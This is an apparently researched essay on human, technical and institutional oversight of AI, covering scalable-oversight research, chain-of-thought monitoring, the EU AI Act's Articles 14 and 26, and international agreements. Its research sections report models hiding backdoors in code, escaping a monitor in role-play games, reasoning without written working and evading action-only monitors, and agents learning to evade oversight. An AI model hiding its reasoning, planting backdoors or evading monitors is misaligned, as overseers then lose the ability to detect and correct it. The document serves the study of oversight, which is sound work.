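In more recent experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued with people for true or false claims. The false claims were just as persuasive as the true ones when people had little confidence in their own answer. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. The models had no opponent to correct them, so the result doesn't contradict the central claim about debate. It does suggest that an opponent is necessary, especially since people tend to ask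 an AI about things they are unsure of.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. Like that judge, the person usually has no opponent to listen to. Reviewers in a hospital or a benefits office are often in this position too. A chatbot normally tries to give the right answer, while an assigned consultant does so only half the time. But when the chatbot is wrong, the reviewer has the same trouble finding out.

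### When the gap grows

If models keep improving and people don't, it matters how quickly oversight gets worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play games against each other. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent that is trying to defeat oversight. The researchers gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they predict how often one player beats another. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

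p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

The effect of a model's general ability on its rating varies by game and role. In Debate, judges got better as their general ability rose, but debaters' results hardly changed. In Backdoor Code, where one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it, general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the one looking for it. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models did better in the hiding role because more of their faults worked, and that the working faults were no harder to detect.

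People might also oversee a much stronger model in stages, using a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the top model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, both in general ability and in the game. Overseeing it directly succeeds 9% of the time. Adding one model halfway between them lowers the overall chance of success to 6%, because each of the two stages has a 200-point gap and a 24% chance of success.

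Overseeing in stages helps if the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, that advantage is cancelled and the overseer wins 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them in capability splits the task into two stages. The overseer at each stage is then 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chance of winning both is 58%. It is therefore worth looking for a game that favours overseers before building a long chain of stages.

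Engels and colleagues calculated from their measured ratings how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the one hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two opposing answers | 51.7% |
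| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The Wargames figure is close to the 9% in the first calculation only by coincidence, because the formula compares ratings within a game, while the table is based on a gap in general ability.

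All four rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger. That pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. The games are simple, and the models were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, although a real overseer that approved a subtly flawed model would then rely on that model at the next stage.

### Reading a model's reasoning

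Developers also need to oversee models after training. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitoring model can check this reasoning for signs of a mistake or an intention to misbehave. The monitor may detect that an agent plans to do something its user has forbidden, even if the monitor couldn't have done the agent's task itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

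Researchers have warned from early on that supervising models by reading their reasoning might not keep working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called visible reasoning a unique but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for safety. Visible reasoning is useful only as long as models write out their hard thinking and what they write reflects what they are doing.

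In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their reasoning when researchers asked them to, which suggested that they would also struggle to disguise it. Evidence from a November study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), was less encouraging. The study examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved their unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they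 become more intelligent.

These causes are awkward for developers, because they are also ordinary ways of making a model better. A company can't simply leave out pretraining.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, Taylor and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection in a simulated test in which the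 monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning.

These tests measured what models can do when researchers tell them to. AISI gives no figures for how often models hide anything in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

When a model's reasoning becomes less useful to monitors, developers might be able to reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three test models with this problem, and monitoring improved in all three. So the decline may be partly a result of what developers choose to reward. It is less clear whether the method also works on the largest models, and whether companies would accept any loss in performance.

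A decline in readable reasoning would also affect institutional oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, and it also counts auditing a model before release as oversight. A regulator that wanted to know why an agent had deleted a hospital's records would probably start with the agent's written reasoning. If that reasoning didn't show what happened, the power to demand it would help the regulator much less.

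### An overseer who already knows what to want

These methods all assume that the overseer has the right to judge the model and has good reasons for his or her preferences. In their account of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues specify that the non-experts are "well aligned" and that the experts will make a good-faith effort. Irving and colleagues give their judge instructions on how to choose a winner. In their example, the judge must decide whether to interview a job applicant called Eve, but they don't say who gave the judge that decision. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the usual assumption mathematically, treating "our true preferences" as a function that gives the right answer to every question and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI.

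According to that paper, researchers have neglected how a model would learn the function. Another question is whose preferences the function describes. "Our" includes people who disagree with each other, and it is not obvious how a single function could represent a dispute between a benefits office that wants to save money and a claimant who needs money for food.

The assumption is reasonable for an experiment. Khan and colleagues could report that human judges were right 88% of the time only because each question about a story had an answer that everybody accepted. Researchers could not make such measurements if they first had to settle who should govern AI.

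The assumption matters once people use the methods outside the laboratory. Suppose the lender who wants to reject applicants from one ethnic group trains a model by debate, and the central claim about debate is true. One debater says the model has rejected everyone the lender wanted to reject, and the other finds three applicants it missed. The lender confirms this and corrects the model.

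## What does the EU AI Act require when it asks for human oversight?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company that sells such a system (the provider) will soon have to make it possible for people to oversee it, and the lender that uses it (the deployer) will have to assign someone to do so. The Act calls this "human oversight". It also gives regulators power over both companies, but mostly uses other terms for that power.

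### From the 2019 guidelines to Article 14

The European Commission's first AI strategy, published in 2018, did not contain the phrase "human oversight". Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find only a precursor there, the idea that people should be able to retrace the steps behind a system's decision. The phrase became prominent with the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an independent expert group set up by the Commission published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

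The guidelines used "oversight" in both main senses under one heading. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary by the think tank cep, reports that people should be able to monitor a system, override its decisions, or choose not to use it. It adds that "public enforcers" must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate. Under the guidelines, a loan officer who overrules a system's score and an inspector who visits the lender would both be exercising oversight.

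The Commission adopted the guidelines in a 2020 White Paper, and Griesel and Matschak list the White Paper's four examples of human oversight. A person might have to approve an output before it takes effect, or might review it afterwards. A person might watch the system in operation and be able to switch it off. Or the designers might build in limits at which the system hands the decision to a person. None of the four involves a regulator. Article 14 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered only oversight of the system by "natural persons", and the Commission put the rules on regulators elsewhere.

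### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 still has this structure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the 2026 amendments, marks no change to the article's wording.

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The words "in use" exclude much of what alignment researchers call oversight, such as rating a model's answers during training.

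Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. This includes risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The loan officer is an additional safeguard, and the provider can't use that safeguard as an excuse for selling a bad model.

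**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows which facts lowered an applicant's score. It can also specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a loan officer read every application that falls just below the threshold. Either type may be enough. The 2019 guidelines said that the less oversight was possible, the more testing a system needed. Article 14 is stricter in this respect because it does not let a provider make up for missing oversight with extra tests.

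**Paragraph 4** lists five things that the assigned people must be able to do. The examples in the table are invented.

| The reviewer must be able to | At the lender, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the model learned from few self-employed people, and noticing when their rejections double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Seeing regular reminders of past scores that were wrong |
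| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 70 means a 70% estimated chance of repayment, not a grade |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving an applicant whom the system scored low |
| Intervene or bring the system safely to a halt | Stopping automatic scoring after a faulty update, so that applications wait for a person |

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a complicated one. The requirement about automation bias is also rather modest, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it. (Whether reviewers do well in practice, and whether anyone can test for it, are separate questions.)

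All five abilities concern the system. None of them lets the loan officer demand the lender's internal emails, change its lending policy or fine it, so they offer little protection if the lender itself wants to discriminate.

**Paragraph 5** adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because a false match can do a lot of harm in those settings.

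### The deployer's side

Under Article 14 alone, a provider could deliver a system with excellent controls that nobody was required to use. The European Commission's *Article 26* fills this gap by requiring the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff. It doesn't have to hire a full-time reviewer, and the article doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle.

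The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for the product. It must also report serious incidents. These duties connect human oversight to institutional oversight, much like the fire alarms that McCubbins and Schwartz described. For example, a loan officer notices a strange pattern, the lender reports it, and a regulator investigates. However, the duty to report falls on the lender, not the loan officer, so the regulator depends on the lender's willingness to report. Applicants are another source of information for regulators, because the deployer must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

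Article 26 also provides for oversight of the police in the institutional sense, though the Act uses the word "authorisation". Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

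### What the Act calls the regulators' work

National market surveillance authorities share enforcement of the Act with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, gave the AI Office sole authority over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it. The second is systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first group has exceptions, including certain systems that banks and other financial institutions provide, so the lender would more likely deal with a national authority.

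Unlike Article 14, the amendments set out enforcement powers for the AI Office. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can order a company to provide information and access to its AI systems. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company breaks the rules, the AI Office can fine it and order it to comply. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The company can then challenge the penalty at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

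| | Human oversight | Institutional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's name for it | "human oversight" | "market surveillance", "supervision and enforcement" |
| Who does it | "natural persons" whom the deployer assigns | Market surveillance authorities, the AI Office |
| Words for watching | understand, monitor, interpret | request information, inspect, investigate |
| Words for acting | disregard, override, reverse, intervene, interrupt | order, prohibit, withdraw, recall, fine |

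These articles use "oversight" for the reviewer and "supervision" for the regulator, which is clearer than the 2019 guidelines. The ambiguous word is now "monitor". Reviewers and deployers both monitor a system's operation, providers run "post-market monitoring", and the AI Office monitors whether companies follow the Act. Outside the Act, "oversight" doesn't always refer to the reviewer. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models uses "risk oversight" for a responsibility inside the provider, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

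Articles 14 and 26 also give inspectors a standard for judging a company's internal checks. At the lender, an inspector could ask whether the loan officer had any training, whether the override button worked, and whether anyone had used it.

### *Aufsicht* and *contrôle*

The Act has equal legal force in every official EU language, so a distinction that exists only in English would be unreliable. Article 14's German heading is *Menschliche Aufsicht*, and *Aufsicht* is also the ordinary word for what regulators do. Banking supervision is *Bankenaufsicht*, a company's supervisory board is its *Aufsichtsrat*, and the data protection regulator in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is an *Aufsichtsbehörde*.

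The French heading of Article 14 is *Contrôle humain*, and the French GDPR calls a data protection regulator an *autorité de contrôle*. *Contrôle* can mean control in the English sense, but it often means checking, such as inspecting tickets on a train. A French reader could therefore read Article 14 as giving humans more power than "oversight" suggests, or as requiring only an inspection.

The German and French translations both use an ambiguous noun for "oversight". Within the Act, readers can still tell the reviewer from the regulator, because market surveillance has its own term, *Marktüberwachung* in German and *surveillance du marché* in French. This is harder across EU digital law, where the same noun can refer to a loan officer's role in one regulation and a public authority's in another. The adjective "human" is then the main clue to which is meant. Translators sometimes add another.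 The German title of a draft ISO/IEC standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), specifies *Aufsicht über KI-Systeme*, oversight "over AI systems".

None of this is likely to cause a serious misunderstanding of Article 14, because the text under the heading in all three versions describes people who watch a system and can stop it.

### A human present, or a human who can intervene

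Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Lawyers commonly read this as a demand for a human in the loop, according to Baum and Laux, who think Article 14 of the AI Act requires something structurally different.

Suppose the lender has a clerk click "approve" on every rejection without reading it. A human approves each rejection before it goes out, so the lender might seem to satisfy the wording of Article 22, but nobody is overseeing the decisions. A second lender sends its rejections out automatically, while a trained loan officer watches the results and can reverse any of them. That lender has a weaker case under Article 22 but a better one under Article 14. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run system like the second lender's may protect applicants more than the human presence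 that Article 22 appears to demand.

The clerk's employer may also have a problem under the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux mention, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the score has already determined the outcome, the clerk's signature may not stop the decision from counting as automated.

Baum and Laux go further and define an overseer as someone whose contribution is *not* needed for a decision to go ahead. This definition fits the ability to override or stop a system, but it fits Article 14(5) poorly, because the Act counts it as human oversight when two people must confirm a match before the deployer can act on it. The White Paper's first example, approval before an output takes effect, fits poorly for the same reason. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms, and they accept that one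 person can be both a necessary step in a decision and its overseer. They warn that such a person may lack critical distance and suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. For reading the Act, it is simpler to say that human oversight can be either a required approval or the ability to override or stop a system, and that having a person present is never enough by itself.

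### Can an AI monitor do the job?

Many companies already use one model to monitor another, and this may be the only way to review every action of an AI agent that takes hundreds an hour. The Act has no separate rules for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act never defines "agent", but that an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is therefore high-risk, and all the duties for high-risk systems apply.

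An AI monitor, however accurate, cannot be the overseer that the Act requires because it is not a natural person. Article 14(1) requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons. The clearest example is Article 14(5), which requires at least two people to confirm a biometric match, so confirmation by one person and one very good model would not be enough.

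The Act leaves a lot of room for a monitor to assist, though. Article 14(3) allows measures built into the system, and Article 14(4) refers to tools for interpreting outputs. A monitor that picks out suspicious decisions and explains them could count as either. The White Paper had already included systems that hand a decision to a person when they reach a built-in limit.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the fullest legal and philosophical case for this arrangement in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each reply, she gains little over writing them herself. If she only looks at totals, she may not notice that the agent has been turning away students who want a supervisor. They propose that she set out rules, values and "escalation conditions"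 before the agent starts. The agent then works alone until it reaches one of these conditions, such as high uncertainty, and hands the matter to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

The secretary is only an illustration, since Article 14 covers high-risk systems. But Baum and colleagues argue that the same method is compatible with Article 14, and they match the method's parts to the abilities listed in paragraph 4. For example, inspecting the agent's record helps a person monitor it, and the triggered hand-offs help a person override or stop it. Their argument is convincing as long as the hand-offs reach someone who can act on them. Without such a person, rules written in advance would not be enough, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues themselves present advance rules as an addition to intervention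 during use.

The difficult cases are those the monitor does not flag. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 3,000 applications a day, 60 of them wrongly, and the monitor, which is another model, flags 100 rejections, including 45 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees only the flagged cases can correct at most 45 mistakes and cannot learn about the other 15. It is doubtful that this reviewer can "duly monitor" the system, as Article 14(4) requires. If the reviewer also reads 100 of the unflagged rejections, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 15 is about 41% on a given day and about 93% over five days. The reviewer would then have some evidence about the monitor as well as the agent. Random checks also help guard against automation bias, because people can trust a monitor too much, as they can the system it checks.

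No regulator has settled how much of the monitoring a company may delegate. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also warn that reinforcement learning may teach an agent to evade oversight, and they conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Baum and colleagues similarly admit that documented rules and regular inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", and they think today's agents probably don't meet their conditions for oversight. They say a company that needs this kind of oversight for a high-risk agent but can't provide it should wait to deploy the agent.

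A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues note that it is unclear whether writing detailed rules for an agent could count as such a modification. If it did, deployers would increase their legal risk by taking oversight seriously.

### When the duties start, and the unfinished standard

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. EU regulators will therefore have powers under the Act for more than a year before there is any legal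 duty on human oversight for them to enforce.

The high-risk rules won't apply to a private lender's system that is on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include one at a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal) is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

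The draft standard for human oversight has a new number. In January 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) had narrowed prEN 18229-1 to logging. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), human oversight is now in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, on which the German standards body invited comments until 7 October.

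The table of contents that DIN has published shows what the drafters think human oversight involves. It has headings for testing reviewers for automation bias, for overloaded reviewers, and for situations where real-time human intervention isn't technically possible. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, review after the event, and intervention triggered by an alert. The last suggests that the drafters expect software to do some of the monitoring and call a person when necessary. The scope published in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* mainly covers organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its system would learn less from the standard about how many loan officers to assign.

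These details will matter because Article 14 gives no figures for how quickly a reviewer must be able to react or how many cases are too many. Yet critics may have little time to influence them. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed their most delayed drafts to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, and to leave any comments for the next version. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the shortcut applies to prEN 18229-3, a hospital that warned in September that its reviewers couldn't react in time might get an answer only in the second edition, after providers had designed their systems around the first.

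## How do international agreements handle the two meanings?

Regulators can fine a company that breaks the EU's AI Act, but international agreements on AI mostly set aims for governments. Each government decides how to meet those aims, so how it handles "oversight" depends a lot on which meaning it has in mind.

### One paragraph, two readings

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) uses "human oversight" for both meanings. Under paragraph 35, states should make sure it is always possible to hold a person or legal entity responsible for any stage of an AI system's life. According to the next sentence, human oversight therefore refers "not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". This inference is odd, because a company can be legally responsible for a system that nobody watches.

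A government that thinks mainly of individual oversight could have its benefits office comply by assigning trained staff to check the system's decisions. Other paragraphs support this reading. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to put their case to a staff member who can "review and correct the decision". Under paragraph 26, a human should have the final say when a decision is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

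If the government thinks mainly of public oversight, it could set up an inspectorate, let a parliamentary committee question the office, or invite claimants to sit on a panel. UNESCO doesn't explain what makes public oversight "inclusive", so a yearly public meeting might qualify even if officials could refuse to answer questions. Such a meeting would not be institutional oversight, because nobody there could demand information or impose consequences.

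The words "not only" suggest that a government should provide both kinds of oversight. But "as appropriate" lets it provide only one, and states apply the whole Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". A government that already has a parliamentary committee could therefore claim to comply without adding any reviewers.

Paragraph 35 does blur the two senses, but that meets only the first of the three conditions for blaming the word.

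### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Unlike the Recommendation, it is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the EU, the United States and eleven of the Council's members among the signatories, though no state had ratified it at the time of writing. As a framework convention, the treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them.

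"Oversight" appears in the headings of Articles 8 and 26 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) distinguishes between these two articles and discusses human oversight mainly under Article 15.

| Article | What the explanatory report describes | Sense of "oversight" |
|---|---|---|
| 8, on transparency and oversight | Anything that helps to "monitor, evaluate, and guide" work on AI systems and their use | All senses |
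| 15, on procedural safeguards | People who review a decision before or after the system makes it | Human oversight |
| 26, on oversight mechanisms | Independent bodies that check compliance with the convention | Institutional oversight |

Article 26, the most specific about institutions, requires each state to have bodies that oversee compliance and to ensure they have independence, powers, expertise and resources. A state can give the job to an existing authority, such as its data protection regulator. For the benefits office, this body would be like the outside auditor, but with legal powers.

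Paragraph 103 of the explanatory report, on Article 15, instead describes oversight by a human reviewer. When an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight". The reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The AI Act has similar requirements for the people whom a deployer must assign to oversight.

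Article 8 is much broader than either. Paragraph 63 lists regulators, audits, codes of practice, technical standards, public consultations, bias-detection tools and education programmes as possible forms of oversight, and paragraph 64 adds protection for whistleblowers. Paragraph 65 distinguishes this general principle from the specific duty in Article 26 but also encourages states to ensure "effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, including human oversight".

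The legal scholar Amoroso (2025) argues in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that Article 8 concerns institutional supervision, such as audits and review boards. Amoroso distinguishes this from human oversight, in which a person directly reviews, approves or overrules individual outputs, but accepts that institutional arrangements may include some human oversight.

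The distinction is useful, but paragraph 63 does not draw it as neatly, since it also counts software for detecting bias as oversight. In Article 8, "oversight" is closer to an umbrella term, so a state can have plenty of oversight in that sense without anyone reviewing individual decisions.

### How the right to human review disappeared

Early drafts of the convention gave people a right to have a human review decisions about them. Amoroso traces what happened to it.

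| Date | What the document contained |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | A preparatory committee's recommendation that the treaty include, at least for the public sector, a right to human review |
| June 2022 | A right to human review of AI decisions that affect people's rights or interests, and the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead of an AI system |
| January 2023 | Similar provisions |
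| July 2023 | The option of dealing with a human, but no right to human review |
| December 2023 | Neither, only a mention in brackets of the "importance of human review/oversight" |
| March 2024 | No mention of human review or human oversight, only "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" |

Under the 2022 draft, a claimant turned down by the benefits system could have insisted that a person review the case. Under the final text, the state must ensure the claimant has effective safeguards, but it could argue that a right of appeal to a court is enough. The claimant keeps a right to know, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system.

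Others in the Council of Europe objected. In March 2024 its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review of automated decisions. In April its Parliamentary Assembly unanimously urged the member states' ministers to add human review to Article 15. The ministers adopted the convention in May without that addition.

It is less clear who wanted the right removed. Amoroso cites accounts that states outside the Council, above all the United States, pressed for weaker wording. The United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics saw this as one of the ways negotiators weakened the treaty to get signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

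These accounts are hard to check because the drafting group met in private. Stoyanova points out that the states' positions are not public, so outsiders can't say precisely how much influence each state had. Amoroso calls this secrecy a departure from the Council's normal practice, but Stoyanova considers it typical and notes that a proposal to publish the records of such negotiations failed as early as the 1960s.

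### Was it confusion or a bargain?

The negotiators almost certainly knew what they were removing, whoever wanted the change. They had the phrase "right to human review", which is plainer than "oversight", and they took it out. In December 2023 the draft still mentioned human review in brackets, which usually means that the parties to a treaty have not agreed on the wording. They are unlikely to have dropped it because they thought the word "oversight" in Article 8 already guaranteed human review.

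The July 2023 draft also dropped several provisions unrelated to the meaning of "oversight", including, according to Stoyanova, people's right of access to relevant records and the direct regulation of private companies. This looks like a general decision to demand less.

American pressure could explain why negotiators removed the right to human review, but so could the choice of a framework convention. The study that first proposed one in 2020 gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. A right to human review creates a detailed duty, so negotiators who accepted this reasoning had grounds to remove the right even without American pressure.

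The convention lacks a safeguard that its early drafts contained, but the word "oversight" probably did not cause the omission. The wording could still mislead people. If a minister tells parliament that the country has joined a treaty requiring "oversight" of AI, members might conclude that a person will check each decision about a benefit claim.

### Can human rights law supply the missing duty?

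Amoroso argues that states have a duty to provide human oversight even though the explanatory report isn't enough to create one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a report that government experts wrote and no state contested can form part of a treaty's context, which gives it considerable weight in interpreting the treaty. But the Council of Europe states at the start of the explanatory report that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

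Amoroso therefore treats the report as a supplementary aid where the treaty is unclear. Article 15 is unclear about which safeguards it requires. Even so, the report only recommends human oversight, using the word "should", and gives it as an example.

Amoroso bases the duty on existing human rights law instead. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must have rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. Courts and other human rights bodies have traditionally applied such duties to dangers like hazardous industry and environmental threats. Amoroso extends them to AI systems that make or inform decisions about people's rights, because these systems make strange errors that even their developers sometimes can't explain. People make different mistakes, so a person can catch some of the system's errors. If no technical safeguard can do this equally well,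 human oversight is indispensable and states must require it.

One strength of Amoroso's argument is that it doesn't depend on what the negotiators wanted. Anyone who read a duty of human oversight into Article 15 alone would have to explain why the negotiators deleted it. The explanatory report also says the convention creates no new human rights obligations, but Amoroso relies on obligations that states already have.

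The weakest step is the claim that nothing can replace a human reviewer. Amoroso thinks that automated processes cannot replicate the distinctive features of human judgement and probably won't in the foreseeable future. That prediction is a risky basis for a legal duty. A court might agree that a state must control the risk but let it choose the method, such as regular audits and an AI monitor that catches more errors than tired staff do.

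The argument also depends on reviewers catching errors. Amoroso recognises that time pressure, deference to superiors and punishment for mistakes can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. A state could therefore meet a duty merely to have reviewers without reducing the risk much. To prevent this, Amoroso wants reviewers to understand both their own field and how the particular system fails, and wants employers to reward them for questioning the system.

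Amoroso also says that people must have power over the system while it operates, either to approve its recommendations beforehand or to override its decisions afterwards. It isn't enough that they programmed or trained it. Among AI researchers, however, "human oversight" can mean programming or training the system.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the shared views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include government officials, company researchers and academics, who took part as individuals. The document sets research priorities and is explicitly not a policy document, so it doesn't bind any government. It is useful for comparing the vocabularies of policy and alignment research because people from both fields worked on it.

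| Passage | Who oversees whom or what | Sense of "oversight" |
|---|---|---|
| "Oversight bodies" need secure ways to test models | Outside bodies examine a developer's systems | Institutional oversight |
| Researchers need methods to "translate human oversight into automated systems" | People's feedback and demonstrations guide a model | Technical oversight, in training |
| Scalable oversight needs more research | Less capable systems supervise more capable ones | Technical oversight |
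| AI agents need human oversight | A person approves, watches or reviews an agent's actions | Human oversight, in use |

The passage on oversight bodies involves both meanings, because the bodies are institutions but they test models. Ideally, the outside testers would have no direct access to the model's parameters, and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran. This would protect the developer's secrets and make it harder to prepare the model for the tests.

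The sentence after the second passage shows that the researchers want to build "proxies for humans" from feedback and demonstrations, so that a system behaves as people want. These proxies provide a training signal, which may improve the system but doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. The second passage is the easiest to misread, because a lawyer who knows Article 14 of the AI Act might think the researchers want to replace reviewers with software.

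The document's section on agents uses "human oversight" much as laws do. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, it recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It cites a Singapore government framework that would require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

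These requests for approval can weaken oversight. Anthropic and Perplexity both warn of approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests begin to accept them without looking. However, Casper and Mindermann cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted the agents more often. These users seem to be moving from being in the loop to being on the loop, which doesn't necessarily mean they are paying less attention.

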